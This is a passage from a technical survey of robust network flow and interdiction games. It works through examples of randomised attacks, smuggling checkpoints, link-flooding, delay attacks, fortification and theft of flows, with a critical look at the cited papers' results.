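| 0.9 to 1 | None |

The adversary interrupts every route with probability 0.8, as required. In general, each edge has an interval of length q_e, so it fails with the right probability. Along any route, the distance from s starts at 0, reaches at least 1, and rises across each edge by at most that edge's length. The route's edges therefore cover everything from 0 to 1. Only the parts of length m_e can leave the route intact, so the attack interrupts it with probability at least 1 minus the sum of the m_e, which is the requirement.

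Matuschke also shows that the result extends beyond routes to exactly those families of sets that satisfy a version of the max-flow min-cut theorem. For other families, deciding whether given probabilities are achievable can be NP-complete, although some distribution always reaches at least 63% of each required probability.

### Why a price is easier than a limit

If each removal has a cost, the average cost of a random attack depends only on the probability that each edge is removed. The adversary can therefore optimise these probabilities first and construct the attacks afterwards. A budget of k, by contrast, limits the number of edges removed in every attack, and the edge probabilities don't determine how many edges fail together. In the last example, the adversary removes 2.1 edges on average but needs to remove three half of the time.

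The problem would be easy to handle if the budget limited only the average number of removals. In the network with twelve small edges, one large edge and three exits, an adversary allowed two removals on average could remove all three exits half of the time and only the large edge otherwise. Average delivery would be 6, compared with 8 when no draw may exceed two removals. The capped program also gives 6. Its value equals the average-budget value in general, because its dual assigns edge probabilities that add up to at most k, and Matuschke's construction turns these probabilities into attacks. The capped program therefore underestimates the administrator's guarantee, because it allows the adversary to exceed k removals in some draws if the average stays within k.

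Matuschke describes the priced game as a Lagrangian relaxation of the budgeted one, which means it replaces a hard limit on a resource with a penalty for using it. Royset and Wood's penalty on removals does the same for definite interdiction.

### Random inspections of illegal flow

Randomising is most practical for an interdictor who can change the attack often, such as police who can move a checkpoint every day, unlike an attacker who bombs a bridge. *Optimal Interdiction of Illegal Network Flow* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2016) studies drug smuggling across the US-Mexico border, where the Border Patrol had 39 tactical checkpoints in 2009 but could staff only a few of them. Smugglers watched the checkpoints and adjusted their routes.

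Here the smugglers play the administrator's role. The interdictor moves first, choosing probabilities for staffing k inspection stations, and the smugglers respond with a flow. A staffed station catches a fixed share of the flow through it. In the running example, suppose the interdictor can staff one station, which catches half of the flow through it. A permanent station on A1 would let 5 units through, and one on B1 would catch nothing. Choosing at random between B1 and B2 would let 4.5 units through.

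Since the game is zero-sum, the minimax theorem shows that the interdictor loses nothing if the smugglers learn the probabilities, as long as they don't learn which stations are open on a given day before they commit to their routes.

The limit on staff makes this problem hard again. Guo and colleagues use column-and-constraint generation, adding the best new staffing plan and the best new route in each round. Finding the best new plan is NP-hard in general, but easy if the network is a tree once the sink is removed. Placing inspectors one at a time achieves at least 63% of the largest possible reduction in flow. Because flow is divisible, their method needs only one smuggling flow per round, rather than a probability distribution over many flows.

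If the interdictor pays for each inspection instead, Matuschke's construction applies. In his example, a smuggler gives up a route once the chance of getting caught is high enough:

> probability of inspection on the route ≥ (gain from smuggling − cost of the route) / penalty

If the penalty is twice the gain and travel is free, the interdictor must inspect each route with probability 1/2. In the running example, inspecting both B edges on half of the days does this with an average of one inspection a day, while inspecting the A edges would take 1.5. *Decomposing Probability Marginals Beyond Affine Requirements* (2023) extends the approach to other kinds of requirements on the routes.

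*Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics* (2026) selects one fixed set of locations to use against many plausible trafficking networks, rather than randomising inspections. This suits measures that are difficult to move.

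## When the form, budget or aim of the attack is uncertain

The models so far assume that the administrator knows k, that the adversary only wants to reduce delivery, and that attacks remove edges. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. In the running example, the best plan for k = 1 guarantees 3 units, but an adversary who can remove two edges will remove both B edges, and nothing will arrive.

No other plan would have done better there. The wrong budget matters more in the earlier network with middle nodes p and q, where two flows are equally good against one removal:

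| Edges removed | Maximum flow | Cautious flow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

An administrator who plans for k = 1 and breaks ties by nominal value picks the maximum flow, which delivers nothing if the adversary can remove two edges.

### Weighting several budgets

Mies and colleagues give each number of removals k a probability q_k and look for the path flow that maximises

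> sum over k of q_k × (amount that arrives after the worst removal of k edges)

In the network above, the cautious flow is better whenever two removals are more likely than none, regardless of the probability of one removal. The earlier method of adding routes and attacks step by step still works, with a separate search for the worst attack of each size.

The model suits an administrator who can estimate how many edges will fail but not which ones. Mies and colleagues prove that its optimal value equals the best average delivery under the least favourable distribution of attacks with the given q_k.

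This helps when the estimates come from past failures. Suppose B1 has failed on a few days and B2 never has. A model that estimates the probability of each exact set of failures would send everything through B2. The weighted model uses only the number of edges that failed each day, so it keeps the even split.

Mies and colleagues also bound the error from using a limited record. Let N be the number of days observed and r_k the share of them with k failures. Let C_k be the total capacity of the k largest edges, and C the largest C_k. If the days are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

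> true weighted value ≥ estimated value − (2/√N) × sum of C_k √r_k − 2C √(8 ln(4/δ)/N)

Suppose one edge fails on 10% of the observed days in the running example and none on the others. The even split then has an estimated value of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.7. With δ = 5%, the guaranteed value is only about 1.8 after a year of daily records and about 4.95 after 10,000 days. The bound is very cautious, since a standard estimate of the one unknown probability would subtract less than 0.4 from 5.7 after a year. But the formula does show that the guarantee weakens when the administrator divides failures into finer classes, such as failures of exposed and of ordinary edges, because the sum of the √r_k grows.

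The weighted model already assumes the worst target for each k, so it still works if the adversary changes targets. But it doesn't protect against an adversary who brings more people than before, because the old records then give the wrong distribution of k.

### Attackers who count their costs

An adversary may also care about the cost of an attack, which the administrator doesn't gain. Okamoto, Hazon and Sycara (2012), in *Solving Non-Zero Sum Multiagent Network Flow Security Games with Attack Costs*, study a sender who has to move a fixed amount through a network. Attacks do not stop the flow but harm each unit that crosses the affected edges. The harm from several attacks adds up, as when a convoy fights its way through several ambushes. The adversary can carry out up to k attacks:

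> sender's payoff: −harm
>
> adversary's payoff: harm − cost of the attacks

If both sides act simultaneously, the sender can treat the game as zero-sum, as in Dahan and Amin's game, and minimise the adversary's payoff. A linear program finds the equilibrium flow:

> minimise k × R + sum of λ_a over all attacks a
>
> for every attack a: R + λ_a ≥ harm from a − cost of a
>
> the flow delivers the required amount, and R and all λ_a ≥ 0

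The objective equals the adversary's total gain from its k best attacks. (The printed program omits R ≥ 0, without which the adversary would have to carry out k attacks even at a loss.)

In one example, the sender must send 1 unit of flow over an upper and a lower route, and k = 1. An attack causes 102 units of harm per unit of flow on the upper route and 3 on the lower. If attacks are free, the sender puts only 3/105 of the flow on the upper route. If attacking the upper route costs 100, the sender puts 103/105 there, because the adversary rarely pays for that attack. The average harm is 2.91 in both cases.

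#### Breaking ties in the sender's favour

Now suppose the adversary sees the flow first. With 103/105 on the upper route, both attacks give the adversary the same net gain of 0.06, but they are very different for the sender:

| Adversary's choice | Harm |
|---|---|
| Attack the lower route | 0.06 |
| Randomise as in the simultaneous game | 2.91 |
| Attack the upper route | 100.06 |

A strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and a weak one assumes that the follower breaks them against the leader. Okamoto and colleagues find neither suitable in this example, because the strong version is too optimistic when the adversary is hostile and the weak version doesn't exist. It doesn't exist because the sender could always do better by changing the flow slightly. Moving a tiny amount to the lower route makes attacking that route strictly better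 for the adversary, and the harm stays close to 0.06.

Such a nudge isn't possible if all the flow has to cross two edges in a row, because the sender then has no choice of route. In their example, attacking the first edge causes harm 5 and costs 3, while attacking the second causes harm 3 and costs 1. The adversary gains 2 either way, so the sender has to expect a harm of 5.

Their refinement, the locally optimal inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, includes only tie-breaks that the sender can bring about. The algorithm works as follows:

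1. Find the equilibrium flow of the simultaneous game.
2. List the attacks that tie for the adversary's last places. If the net gains are 10, 10, 8, 7, 7 and 7 and k = 4, the adversary will certainly carry out the first three attacks and can choose any one of the others.
3. For each tied attack, use a linear program to look for an additional flow that makes it at least as attractive as the other tied attacks.
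4. Choose the attack whose additional flow causes the least harm, and repeat until all places are filled.
5. Add a tiny multiple of the chosen flows to the original flow, and scale the result back to the required amount.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but Okamoto and colleagues give only small worked examples and no computational tests. Step 4 can also choose the wrong attack. The additional flow can be arbitrarily small, so the total harm depends almost entirely on the harm to the original flow. Tied attacks have equal net gains, so the one that costs the adversary least does the least harm to that flow. Suppose attacking the upper route causes harm 5 per unit of flow and costs 2, while attacking the lower route causes harm 6 per unit and costs nothing. The attacks tie when 8/11 of the flow takes the upper route. Step 4 steers the adversary to the upper route because 5 is less than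 6, but the harm there is 3.64, compared with 1.64 on the lower route.

Planning close to a tie also requires accurate knowledge of the adversary's costs. In the first example, if attacking the upper route costs 99 instead of 100, the adversary attacks it and the harm jumps to about 100. A safety margin adds little harm here. A sender who plans for a cost of 90 puts 93/105 on the upper route and suffers a harm of 0.34, as long as the true cost is above 90.

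#### An unknown number of attacks

If the adversary can attack both routes, a sender who plans for only one attack suffers a harm of 100.11. The right plan for k = 2 puts 100/102 on the upper route, which makes attacking that route just unprofitable. The average harm under this plan is 3.

When the budget is uncertain, Okamoto and colleagues weight the adversary's gain for each k by the probability of that k, much as Mies and colleagues weight delivery. This version stays easy to solve because harms from different attacks add up, so the split into routes doesn't matter. In the example, the sender should switch to the plan for k = 2 if the probability of two attacks exceeds 1/34, or about 3%. The same approach covers uncertainty about harms and costs. With every weight set to 1, it also covers several adversaries who act independently.

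### Flooding links with unwanted traffic

In a link-flooding attack on the internet, the adversary uses many hijacked computers to fill a link with useless traffic. Its budget is an amount of traffic rather than a number of edges, and it can block a link partly. Yang and Hespanha, in *Modeling and mitigating link-flooding distributed denial-of-service attacks*, study a router that divides traffic among parallel links:

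> traffic that gets through on a link = the smaller of the planned traffic and the capacity left by the attack

The router maximises the total flow that gets through. The adversary may care more about some links than others, so it gives each link l a priority γ_l between 0 and 1 and minimises the weighted total. There is an optimal attack that either fills or ignores every link, except possibly one that it partly fills. Choosing which links to fill is NP-hard in general, because it includes the knapsack problem as a special case, but it is easy if all capacities are equal.

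For equal capacities, Yang and Hespanha give a formula for the strong Stackelberg equilibrium:

> share of traffic on link l = (1/γ_l) / (sum of 1/γ over all links)

It requires the traffic planned for each link to fit alongside the attack traffic left over after the adversary has filled as many links as it can. The router sends less over links that the adversary values more, until all of these attacks are equally good for the adversary. A weak equilibrium exists only if all priorities are equal, and then the even split is best. Otherwise, the router can get arbitrarily close to the strong equilibrium's result by changing the shares slightly.

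Suppose an adversary can fill one of two links, each with capacity 1, and the router has 1 unit of legitimate traffic to send. With priorities 2/3 and 1, the formula gives shares of 3/5 and 2/5. If the router sends 0.59 over the first link and the rest over the second, the adversary fills the second and 0.59 gets through, compared with 0.5 under an even split. But if the adversary actually values both links equally, it fills the first and only 0.41 gets through.

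#### An unknown amount of attack traffic

Grimsman, Hespanha and Marden (2020), in *Stackelberg Equilibria for Two-Player Network Routing Games on Parallel Networks*, consider a router that knows only a range for the amount of attack traffic. For each amount in that range, they compare the traffic blocked under one fixed routing with the traffic that would be blocked under the best routing for that amount. The router chooses the fixed routing that minimises the largest difference.

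In their example, two links have capacities 3 and 6, the router has to send 5 units, and the attack traffic is between 4 and 7. The best choice is to send 2 units over the small link and 3 over the large one:

| Attack traffic | Blocked if the router knows the amount | Blocked with 2 and 3 units |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |

The router loses at most 0.5 units by not knowing the amount of attack traffic. For two links, Grimsman and colleagues find that this loss is a quarter of the length of the overlap between the range of possible attack amounts and the interval between the two capacities, and zero if they don't overlap. (Their printed theorem swaps these two cases.) The formula holds only if there is enough legitimate traffic. If the router sends only 1 unit and the attack traffic is between 3 and 6, the loss is 0.25, not the 0.75 that the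 formula gives.

#### Learning the adversary's response

Yang and Hespanha use a neural network when the router knows neither the adversary's priorities nor its capacity. The router tries 500 random routings and records how much traffic gets through on each link, without needing to observe the attacks. The neural network learns from these records to predict the result of any routing, and the router then adjusts its routing in small steps that raise the predicted total traffic.

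In the simulations, every link had capacity 1, legitimate traffic was half the total capacity, and the adversary could fill half of the links, or two out of three. An even split is a useful comparison because it requires no learning. Its results follow from the model:

| Links | Priorities | Even split | Learned routing | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Equal | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2/3, 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
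| 3 | Equal | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1, 3/4, 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Equal | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/2, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.2 |
| 6 | Equal | 1.5 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 10 | Equal | 2.5 | 2.30 | 2.5 |

Learning helped when the adversary valued links differently. When it valued them equally, the learned routing at best matched the even split, and was about 8% worse with ten links. Learning is difficult partly because the result jumps where the adversary switches targets, and the best routing lies at such a jump. Predictions improved when the model had to predict the traffic on each link as well as the total.

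Yang and Hespanha prove no guarantee for the learned routing, and they assume that the adversary always responds to the same routing in the same way. With two links, an adversary who knows about the learning could exploit this by acting during the 500 trials as if the first link had a priority of only 0.01. The router would then move about 99% of the traffic to that link, and the adversary could fill it, letting only about 1% through. An even split guarantees that half gets through.

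### Attacks that cause delays

An attack may slow an edge down without closing it. Modelling this requires a flow over time, in which each edge has a travel time, its capacity limits how much flow can enter per unit of time, and only flow that reaches t before a deadline T counts. In *Robust Flows over Time*, Corinna Gottschalk and co-authors let the adversary lengthen the travel times of up to k edges, each by a given amount. The administrator chooses routes, rates and departure times in advance and cannot change them, and flow cannot wait at intermediate nodes.

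Suppose that every edge in the running example takes 1 hour to cross, its capacity is per hour, and the deadline is 10 hours. Flow that leaves in the first 8 hours arrives on time, so the administrator can deliver 6 × 8 = 48 units:

| Attack on B1 | 3 units per hour on each B edge | All 6 units per hour on B1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 48 |
| Delay of 3 hours | 39 | 30 |
| Removal | 24 | 0 |

The even split is still best, but putting everything on one edge is not as bad as before. A delay longer than the deadline has the same effect as a removal, so this model includes the earlier path model as a special case.

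Delays can also overload an edge, because two shipments that would cross it one after the other can arrive together if the first is late. Gottschalk and co-authors require a plan to respect all capacities before the deadline whatever the adversary delays, and prove that even checking this is NP-hard. In their proof, each link of a graph becomes a shipment, and each vertex becomes an edge that the adversary can delay. A shipment reaches a shared final edge at one critical moment only if the adversary delays the edges for both endpoints of its link. With c delays, the adversary can overload the final edge exactly when the graph has a clique of c vertices.

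#### Keeping the rates constant

Plans with constant rates avoid such collisions. A temporally repeated flow sends flow at a fixed rate along each route for as long as it can still arrive on time. Without an adversary, some such flow is always optimal. The best such flow against delays can also be computed quickly if every route meets the deadline even under the worst delays. The loss from each delayed edge is then its flow rate times its delay, and losses on the same route add up.

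Constant rates can reduce the guarantee, however. Suppose three edges with travel times 0, 1 and 2 lead to a node, followed by one safe edge with no travel time. All capacities are 1, the deadline is 3, and the adversary can delay two of the first three edges enough that their flow misses the deadline. The administrator can send 1 unit over each of these edges at the start. The units reach the safe edge one after another, and one always arrives in time. With constant rates, the three routes have to share the safe edge throughout, and the best guarantee is 6/11. In some other networks, the best guarantee with varying rates is T times as high as with constant rates. But if all delays are finite, the ratio between the two guarantees approaches 1 as the deadline grows, because the possible loss stays fixed while the total delivery increases.

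#### One delayed edge

For k = 1 without travel times, finding the best path flow is easy. With travel times and whole-number rates, Gottschalk and co-authors prove that no fast algorithm can approximate the best guarantee within any factor, even for k = 1, unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms. In the networks used for their proof, the best guarantee is 1 if two suitable routes share no edge and 0 otherwise.

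*Robust static and dynamic maximum flows* states that the path model with a single delayed edge is also NP-hard when flow is divisible. The proof starts from the Partition problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The network is a chain with one stage for each number. Each stage has a fast edge and a slow edge that takes longer by that number. The deadline allows each route half the total extra time. Two routes that share no edge use every slow edge between them, so both can be on time only if the numbers split equally. Biefel and co-authors conclude that a flow can guarantee more than 0 only in that case.

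This step overlooks flows that use three routes. For example, the numbers 2, 2 and 2 can't be split into two groups with equal sums, and the deadline allows 3 units of extra time. The administrator can use three routes, each with the slow edge at a different stage, so each route needs only 2 extra units. No edge lies on all three routes, so some flow always arrives on time. The theorem may still be true, but this argument doesn't prove it. The paper's hardness proof for the subpath model with one delay uses the same networks and has the same gap.

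The edge model can still be solved for any k by a linear program, but the program has a copy of each edge for every time step, so it becomes large when there are many steps before the deadline. As in the version without travel times, the edge model's guarantee can be lower than the path model's by any factor.

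## Protecting edges or adding capacity before the attack

An administrator with time and money before an attack can change the network as well as the flow. In the running example with k = 1, no flow guarantees more than 3 units without rerouting, because the adversary can cut the busier B edge. If a wall or a guard makes B1 immune, the administrator can send all 6 units over it. The adversary's best target is then an A edge, and 4 units arrive. If A1 is made immune instead, the guarantee stays at 3 units, because the adversary can still cut a B edge.

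Most work on protection, also called fortification or hardening, assumes that the administrator chooses the flow only after the attack. Ghosh and Jaillet distinguish such games from their own, in which the first move is the flow itself. The three stages are protecting, attacking and routing, so the models are called defender-attacker-defender models. Let w_e be 1 if the administrator protects edge e, and let r be the number of edges that the administrator can protect. With μ and y for the attack and the flow, as in network interdiction, the problem is

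> max over w, min over μ, max over y of the amount that y delivers
>
> where at most r of the w_e and at most k of the μ_e equal 1
>
> for every edge e: μ_e ≤ 1 − w_e and y_e ≤ u_e × (1 − μ_e)

The order of moves changes which edges deserve protection. Here are the best guarantees in the running example with k = 1:

| Edges protected | Flow chosen before the attack, no rerouting | Flow chosen after the attack |
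|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 (B1) | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 (all A edges) |
| 4 | 6 (all A edges and B1) | 6 |

If the flow is chosen after the attack, either B edge can replace the other, so only the A edges matter. Protecting one or two of them doesn't help, because the adversary attacks an unprotected one. An administrator who adds protections one at a time and stops when the next one brings no gain would therefore protect no edges.

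Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, make a related objection to the military habit of ranking assets by priority and protecting them in that order. The best set of n + 1 assets to protect need not contain the best set of n. Similarly, a town with one bomb-disposal truck would station it in the centre, but with two trucks it would choose two other places.

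### Solving the three stages

Brown and colleagues first use duality to merge the attack and the routing into one integer program, as in ordinary interdiction. For a given set of protected edges, this program finds the best attack. A second program, the master problem, chooses which edges to protect, and the two take turns. In the maximum flow version, each attack μ gives the master problem one inequality for the guarantee λ:

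> λ ≤ amount delivered after μ + sum of u_e w_e over the edges that μ removes

The inequality holds because protecting an edge would have saved at most that edge's capacity. In the running example, the attacks on A1, A2 and A3 each give λ ≤ 4 + 2w for the attacked edge. With two protections, at least one of the three right-hand sides stays at 4, so 4 is the best guarantee. With three, all of them rise to 6.

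Brown and colleagues tested the method on a standard model of an electric grid with 48 nodes and 69 power lines. The attacker could hit four lines and the defender could protect eight. Each megawatt-hour of unmet demand cost $1,000.

| Protected lines | Cost per hour after the best attack |
|---|---|
| None | $915,023 |
| The four lines in the best attack on the unprotected grid, plus the best four others | $538,192 |
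| The best eight lines | $421,028 |

The best plan protects only two of the four lines that the attacker would hit in the unprotected grid. The attacker then no longer hits the other two, because they were worth hitting only in combination with the protected ones. Protecting all four raises the cost by 28%, even with the best choice of remaining protections.

The same team examined part of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve in Louisiana, where two storage sites feed refineries, ports and export pipelines. This time they compared three options by hand and solved only the attacker's problem for each. Without protection, destroying the two storage sites stops all the oil. If the operator protects a backbone that links the sites to the rest of the network, an attacker must destroy at least seven other components to cut the maximum output below half. Protecting everything within ten miles of each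 site preserves three quarters of the capacity, regardless of the number of attacks.

#### Attacks that the administrator must block

In 2006, Brown and colleagues could not yet solve the problem for full-scale grids. Their method also needs a last stage with a usable dual, which rules out many problems with indivisible goods. *A Backward Sampling Framework for Interdiction Problems with Fortification* (Lozano and Smith, 2017) presents a method that avoids duality. It keeps a sample of possible final plans, such as routes, and finds the attack that does the most damage if the administrator can choose only from the sample. This can overestimate the damage, so the method then computes the administrator's best reply from all possible plans and adds it to the sample. These steps repeat until the estimated and true damage agree, which shows that the attack is optimal.

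For the first stage, they use the best guarantee found so far. Any attack that leaves no more than this is critical, meaning that a better plan must protect at least one of the edges it removes. The running example with k = 2 and the flow chosen last shows how far this simple rule goes. Protecting B1 guarantees 2 units. To guarantee more, the administrator would have to satisfy all these conditions:

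- Protect B1 or B2, because removing both leaves nothing.
- Protect A1 or A2, because removing both leaves 2 units.
- Protect A1 or A3, for the same reason.
- Protect A2 or A3, for the same reason.

The last three conditions require two protected A edges, so the administrator needs three protections in total. With one or two protections, the administrator can guarantee at most 2 units. The search can stop once no set of protections satisfies all the listed conditions.

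Lozano and Smith tested the method on shortest routes, where an attack lengthens an edge, rather than on maximum flows. It took an average of 1.7 seconds on grids with 902 nodes, three protections and three attacks, compared with 767 seconds for the best earlier algorithm. It solved most cases on the New Jersey road network, which has 330,386 nodes. The number of attacks affected the running time much more than the number of protections. On ten grids with four protections, raising the number of attacks from four to eight increased the average time from about 7 seconds to 20 minutes, and with ten attacks the method solved only two of the ten grids within four hours. With four attacks, raising the number of protections from four to twenty increased the average only from 7 to 37 seconds. Leitner, Ljubić and colleagues (2021), in *An Exact Method for Fortification Games*, later solved the largest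 road networks that had remained unsolved. Their inequalities resemble those of Brown and colleagues, but also work when the last stage is NP-hard.

#### One level harder than interdiction

If r and k are small and fixed, the administrator can try every combination of protections and attacks in polynomial time. *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) proves that for large budgets, protecting a maximum flow is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class one level above NP, even if all edges are equally hard to protect and equally hard to attack.

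The proof starts from the problem of choosing r vertices of a graph so that every clique of ℓ vertices contains at least one of them. The network has a node for each link of the graph, and s sends 1 unit to each of these nodes. The unit can continue to either end of its link, and each vertex has one large edge to t. An adversary with ℓ removals does best by cutting the large edges from the ℓ vertices of a clique, which stops the units for all links between them. With ℓ = 4, this attack stops 6 units, while any other four removals stop at most 5. The administrator can keep the loss to 5 exactly when protecting r large edges is enough to include a vertex from every clique of four. As with maximum robust flow for large budgets, a compact integer program is therefore unlikely to exist, which explains why all the methods above alternate between the players.

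### Protection that sometimes fails

Guarding an edge rarely makes it invulnerable. *A Successive Refinement Algorithm for Tri-Level Stochastic Defender-Attacker Problems* (Affar and Medal, 2024) gives both sides six units of resources and allows up to two on each edge. In its example, the chance that an attacked edge fails equals the attacker's share of the units on it, so one attacking unit against two defending units succeeds with probability 1/3, and two against two with probability 1/2.

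The usual model assumes perfect protection. Its plan puts two units of protection on each of three edges, with a predicted flow of 30, but the expected flow is only 10 against an attacker who knows the real probabilities. The best plan spreads the six units over five edges and has an expected flow of about 19.7. Such plans are difficult to find because protection decisions change the probabilities of the outcomes. Affar and Medal's algorithm starts with a coarse description of the possible outcomes and refines it only where necessary. It was up to 66 times as fast as solving the full problem directly.

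Spreading also helps in the running example if the administrator chooses the flow first and nobody can reroute it. Suppose the protection on B1 stops an attack only half of the time. Sending all 6 units over B1 then guarantees 3 on average, no more than without protection. With 4 units on B1 and 2 on B2, an attack on any edge costs 2 units on average, so the expected delivery is 4, as with perfect protection. (If the protection fails, though, only 2 units arrive.)

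In all these models, the adversary can see which edges are protected. Brown and colleagues point out that if a defence is hidden, the adversary may waste an attack on it. If the adversary sees 6 units on B1 but doesn't know that B1 is immune, it will attack B1, and all 6 units will arrive instead of 4. Hiding the protection works only until the adversary learns of it.

### Adding capacity

Instead of guarding edges, the administrator can enlarge them. *Robustifying networks for flow problems against edge failure* considers a network with many pairs of senders and receivers, each with its own demand. The administrator has D units of extra capacity and adds δ_e to edge e. The adversary removes a set S of k edges, and the administrator then routes the largest possible fraction λ of every demand:

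> max over δ, min over S, max over flows of λ
>
> where the flow carries the fraction λ of every demand
>
> for every edge e outside S: flow on e ≤ u_e + δ_e
>
> for every edge e in S: flow on e = 0
>
> sum of δ_e ≤ D, and all δ_e ≥ 0

A second version keeps the demands fixed and minimises the worst total delay, so its stages are min, max and min. The delay on an edge may be proportional to its flow or rise steeply as the edge nears capacity.

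An attack also destroys the capacity added to the removed edges. In the running example, with 3 extra units and the flow chosen last, putting all 3 on A1 is useless, since the adversary removes A1 and leaves 4 units as before. Adding 1 unit to each A edge raises the guarantee to 6, because any two of them can now carry 6. The attacks on the A edges give these inequalities:

> after removing A1: λ ≤ 4 + δ_A2 + δ_A3
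>
> after removing A2: λ ≤ 4 + δ_A1 + δ_A3
>
> after removing A3: λ ≤ 4 + δ_A1 + δ_A2

With only one sender and receiver, λ can stand for the amount delivered. Adding up the inequalities gives 3λ ≤ 12 + 2 × 3, so no other use of the 3 units can guarantee more than 6. The inequalities also show that protecting an edge helps only against attacks on that edge, while adding capacity to it helps only against attacks on other edges.

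Each additional guaranteed unit of flow requires 1.5 units of capacity, up to a guaranteed flow of 6 units. Beyond that, each additional unit requires 3.5 units of capacity, because either B edge may have to carry all the flow and so both must be enlarged too.

Capacity can be added in any amount, which makes the first stage easier than with all-or-nothing protection. After any given attack, the best flow is a concave function of the capacities, and so is the minimum over all attacks. The paper's algorithm finds the worst attack on the current network, calculates how much another unit of capacity on each edge would increase the flow after that attack, and adds the result as a linear constraint. It then chooses new capacities and repeats.

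To find the worst attack, the algorithm tries every set of k edges. It removes edges one at a time, so only one capacity changes between calculations, and it saves time by starting each calculation from the previous solution. On telecommunication networks from SNDlib, this method matched two standard solvers in all tests and was nearly ten times as fast in several. It must still try every set, so it suits small attack budgets. The paper tests the delay version only in simulation and leaves its theory for later work.

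In *Mitigating Interdiction Risk with Fortification*, the operator can spend one budget on adding capacity, protecting existing capacity or both, without knowing the demand in advance. The operator aims to minimise the expected harm from shortfalls after an attack.

### A thief instead of a saboteur

*Protection of Flows under Targeted Attacks* (Matuschke, McCormick and colleagues, 2016) describes an adversary who steals goods from individual routes and leaves the edges intact. It compares this adversary to train robbers who attack each train at the most vulnerable point of its journey. The thief has a budget T, and stealing 1 unit on edge e costs c_e. Stolen goods are lost.

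The best theft is easy to find. The thief steals from each route at the edge where theft uses the least budget per unit, starting with the routes where that amount is lowest, until the budget runs out. Concentrating the flow is no longer dangerous in itself. If stealing a unit uses 1 unit of budget on every edge and T = 3, then 3 of the 6 units in the running example arrive, whether or not all 6 are sent through B1.

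The split into routes can still matter, even when the flow on each edge stays the same. Suppose each A edge carries 2 units and each B edge carries 3. Stealing a unit costs 3 on A1, 2 on B1 and 1 on the other edges, and the thief's budget T is 5. If the 2 units on A1 continue over B1, stealing them costs 2 each. The thief takes the other 4 units first and has enough budget left for only half a unit more, so 1.5 units arrive. If the units from A1 continue over B2 instead, every unit in the network costs 1 to steal, and only 1 arrives.

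To find the best plan, the administrator guesses the highest price γ that the thief will pay for a unit. If c_P is the lowest theft cost on route P, the problem becomes

> maximise sum of min(c_P/γ, 1) × x_P over all routes P − T/γ

subject to the capacities. Trying each edge's theft cost as γ and keeping the best result solves the problem in polynomial time. The program has a variable for every route, but its dual only needs shortest-path calculations on the edges whose theft costs reach a given level. For goods in whole units, the problem is NP-hard.

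#### Buying protection

The administrator may also be able to set the theft costs. Let raising the cost of theft on edge e to c_e cost g_e × c_e for every unit that crosses it, and let the administrator have a protection budget of H. This looks harder, because the cost multiplies two unknowns, the flow and the protection. But some best plan makes theft equally expensive on every edge in use that needs protection. Extra protection on one edge of a route is wasted if the thief can strike at another, and if some routes are safer than others, the administrator can even them out without losing anything. The theft cost is then H divided by the sum of g_e x_e, and the surviving flow is

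> total flow − (T/H) × sum of g_e x_e over all edges e

This is another minimum-cost flow problem, so it is easy to solve, even when the flow must be in whole units, as long as the capacities are whole numbers. In the running example with every g_e = 1 and H = 24, sending 6 units, each over two edges, makes theft cost 2 per unit. A thief with T = 6 takes 3 units, and the other 3 arrive. With T = 12, the thief takes all 6.

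Matuschke and colleagues prove that if the edges already have some free protection and the administrator can only add to it, even deciding whether any flow can survive becomes NP-hard. No fast algorithm can therefore approximate the best result within any factor unless P = NP.

In their proof, the administrator tries to save part of one well-protected unit by sending M cheap units along another route as decoys. A thief with a budget of 2M − 1 spends M on the decoys and has M − 1 left, which is too little to steal all of the well-protected unit, since it costs M. But the administrator pays for added protection on everything that crosses an edge. If the two routes share an edge, protecting the valuable unit there also means paying to protect the decoys, which the administrator's budget doesn't allow. This therefore works only if the network has two suitable routes with no edge in common, and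 finding such routes is NP-hard.
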